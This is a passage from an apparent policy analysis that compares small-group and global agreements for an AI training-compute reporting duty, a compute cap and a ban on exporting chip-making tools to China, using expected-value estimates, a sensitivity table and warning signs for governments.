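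| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | about 290,000 | $9 billion |

If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, a pact between the United States, China and a few rich states could cover nearly everyone able to exceed it, at least for a year or two. The same pact would leave out hundreds of companies and universities if the cap were 10^24 FLOP. A small group is therefore most likely to make a cap work when the limit is high, but a high limit also permits more dangerous models.

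The chance that a group's rule later becomes global matters much more for a cap than for reporting. If the group's cap has a 30% chance of becoming global, its score once adopted rises from 0.1 to 0.31. If the group also has a 60% chance of adopting the cap, the global route would need more than a 23% chance of success to do better. With the same 60% chance of adoption, a 3% chance of widening would match a direct global attempt with a 9% chance of success. But if the group's chance of adoption is only 10%, the chance of widening would have to be almost 90% to match that attempt. Starting with a small group therefore helps only if its cap is much easier to adopt than a global one, which is doubtful for a cap that includes the United States.

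### Why the purpose of the rule changes the ranking

A cap can be less effective than a reporting rule with the same members. Reporting is a total-effort good, so partial coverage is still useful, but a cap is close to a weakest-link good, whose value depends on the country that does the least.

A rule can also change type when its purpose changes. If governments want reports mainly to catch developers who are trying to hide and can rent chips outside the group, the duty may be worth no more than the 0.2 assumed for the cap. A global duty then becomes attractive at a chance of about 0.08 instead of 0.47.

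The reverse can happen with a cap. Some governments may want only a year or two to prepare defences, so the delay is most of the benefit. If the delay is worth 0.6, the group's cap scores 0.5 once adopted, and the global route needs a chance above 0.38 to be the better option. Ministers should therefore decide what a cap is for before choosing which countries to invite.

### A ban on selling chip-making tools to one state

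A global version of this ban makes no sense if it includes China, the target, because China would have to agree to its own exclusion. Its consent would also add nothing to the ban's effect, since the ban binds the sellers. If governments applied a limit to every state equally, for example by inspecting all advanced chip factories, that would be a different rule with a different purpose.

The useful comparison is between a small and a larger group of suppliers. In the formula, "relevant compute" becomes the tools that China can't make for itself. The Netherlands and Japan therefore matter a great deal. A state that makes no such tools adds little unless dealers could resell them through it. The group should add new suppliers and transit countries as they appear.

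The loss is the most disputed input. The Hindustan Times cites the broker Bernstein's estimate that Chinese firms' share of chip-making tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The article also suggests that a ban on servicing could put ASML's existing machines in the hands of Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography firm, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. A stricter ban could therefore reduce China's output now but help its toolmakers later.

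So far the substitutes haven't closed the gap in advanced chips. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030 or later. It also estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it could get from Chinese makers. Market share across all chip-making tools can rise quickly while substitutes still can't perform the most advanced steps, because many of those tools make ordinary chips.

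The ban would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and the Hindustan Times warns that China couldn't expand this production without new DUV machines. Toolmakers would lose Chinese revenue that helps pay for their research. A ban limited to plants that make advanced chips would avoid some of these losses, but chipmakers could evade it more easily by moving machines between plants.

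### Which inputs change the answer

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. Each figure is the chance of adoption that the global route would need to beat a closed group.

| Change to the inputs | Reporting duty | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Group's chance of adoption falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Group binds 70% of compute instead of 80% | 0.41 | No change |
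| Group's compliance falls from 90% to 66% | 0.33 | No change |
| Loss from outsiders' reaction rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Delay is worth 0.4 instead of 0.2 | No change | 0.23 |
| Global compliance falls from 80% to 60% | 0.63 | 0.10 |

For reporting, the group stays ahead in every row if the global route has a 16% chance of adoption. At 25%, the global route is slightly ahead in one row, where the group's own chance of adoption is halved. An adviser should therefore spend most of their time on whether the United States would join, and much less on whether the group will cover 70% or 80% of compute.

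The ranking is less stable for the cap. With a 9% chance of global agreement, the global route is slightly ahead, with an expected effect of 0.07 compared with 0.06 for the group, but it falls behind if the delay is given more weight or global compliance is worse. Both routes are unlikely to achieve much on these inputs, and neither result would justify giving up on the other route.

The formula probably overstates the value of a global cap as well. It counts 80% compliance as 80% of the benefit, but a single capable member that cheats could do as much damage as a non-member. The chance of catching that member in time matters more than the average compliance rate. Treaties outside trade and finance also have a poor record of achieving their aims, so 80% is an optimistic estimate for either rule.

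### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for fairness. A tool ban gets the same score whether the countries that join it share the cost or leave most of it to ASML, and a reporting duty gets the same score whether or not the states that host the data centres helped write it. Unfairness can reduce compliance later, and it is also a reason for a government to reject a rule that works.

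The formula also leaves out abuse of power. A register of large training runs would show officials what their own companies and foreign rivals were building, and some would be tempted to use that information for industrial advantage. A worldwide cap would give its governing council far more power than a register would give those officials.

Each attempt also affects the next. A group that reports its members' training runs gains staff, definitions and records that a wider agreement could use, but if China regards the group as hostile, later talks may be harder. A failed global negotiation could waste years, or it could leave a draft to use after a crisis. These effects could easily outweigh a difference of 0.01 in the cap's score.

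### Signs that a choice is going wrong

A government can write down its estimates when it chooses a route and check them every year. Several developments should make it reconsider:

- Members seek exemptions, or the lead state sells them. Dutch critics of further controls on ASML already point to Nvidia's permission to sell chips to China.
- Outsiders build substitutes for the most advanced products. A Chinese EUV machine in regular use would be a much more serious sign than another rise in Chinese firms' share of all tool sales.
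- The threshold stays where it is while ordinary models pass it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP, a figure based on the technology of 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to an update.
- Reports arrive late, say little or stop. Regulators then have a legal duty on paper but can't tell who is training what.
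- Compute grows faster outside the group than inside it. If the share bound by the reporting duty fell from 80% to 60%, its score once adopted would fall from 0.62 to 0.44.
- Global talks produce more meetings but no text. After a year or two, negotiators should at least have agreed on how to count training compute and which runs the rule would cover.
- The group changes its entry terms whenever an outsider comes close to meeting them. Outsiders will then stop trying, and the group should no longer count on widening.
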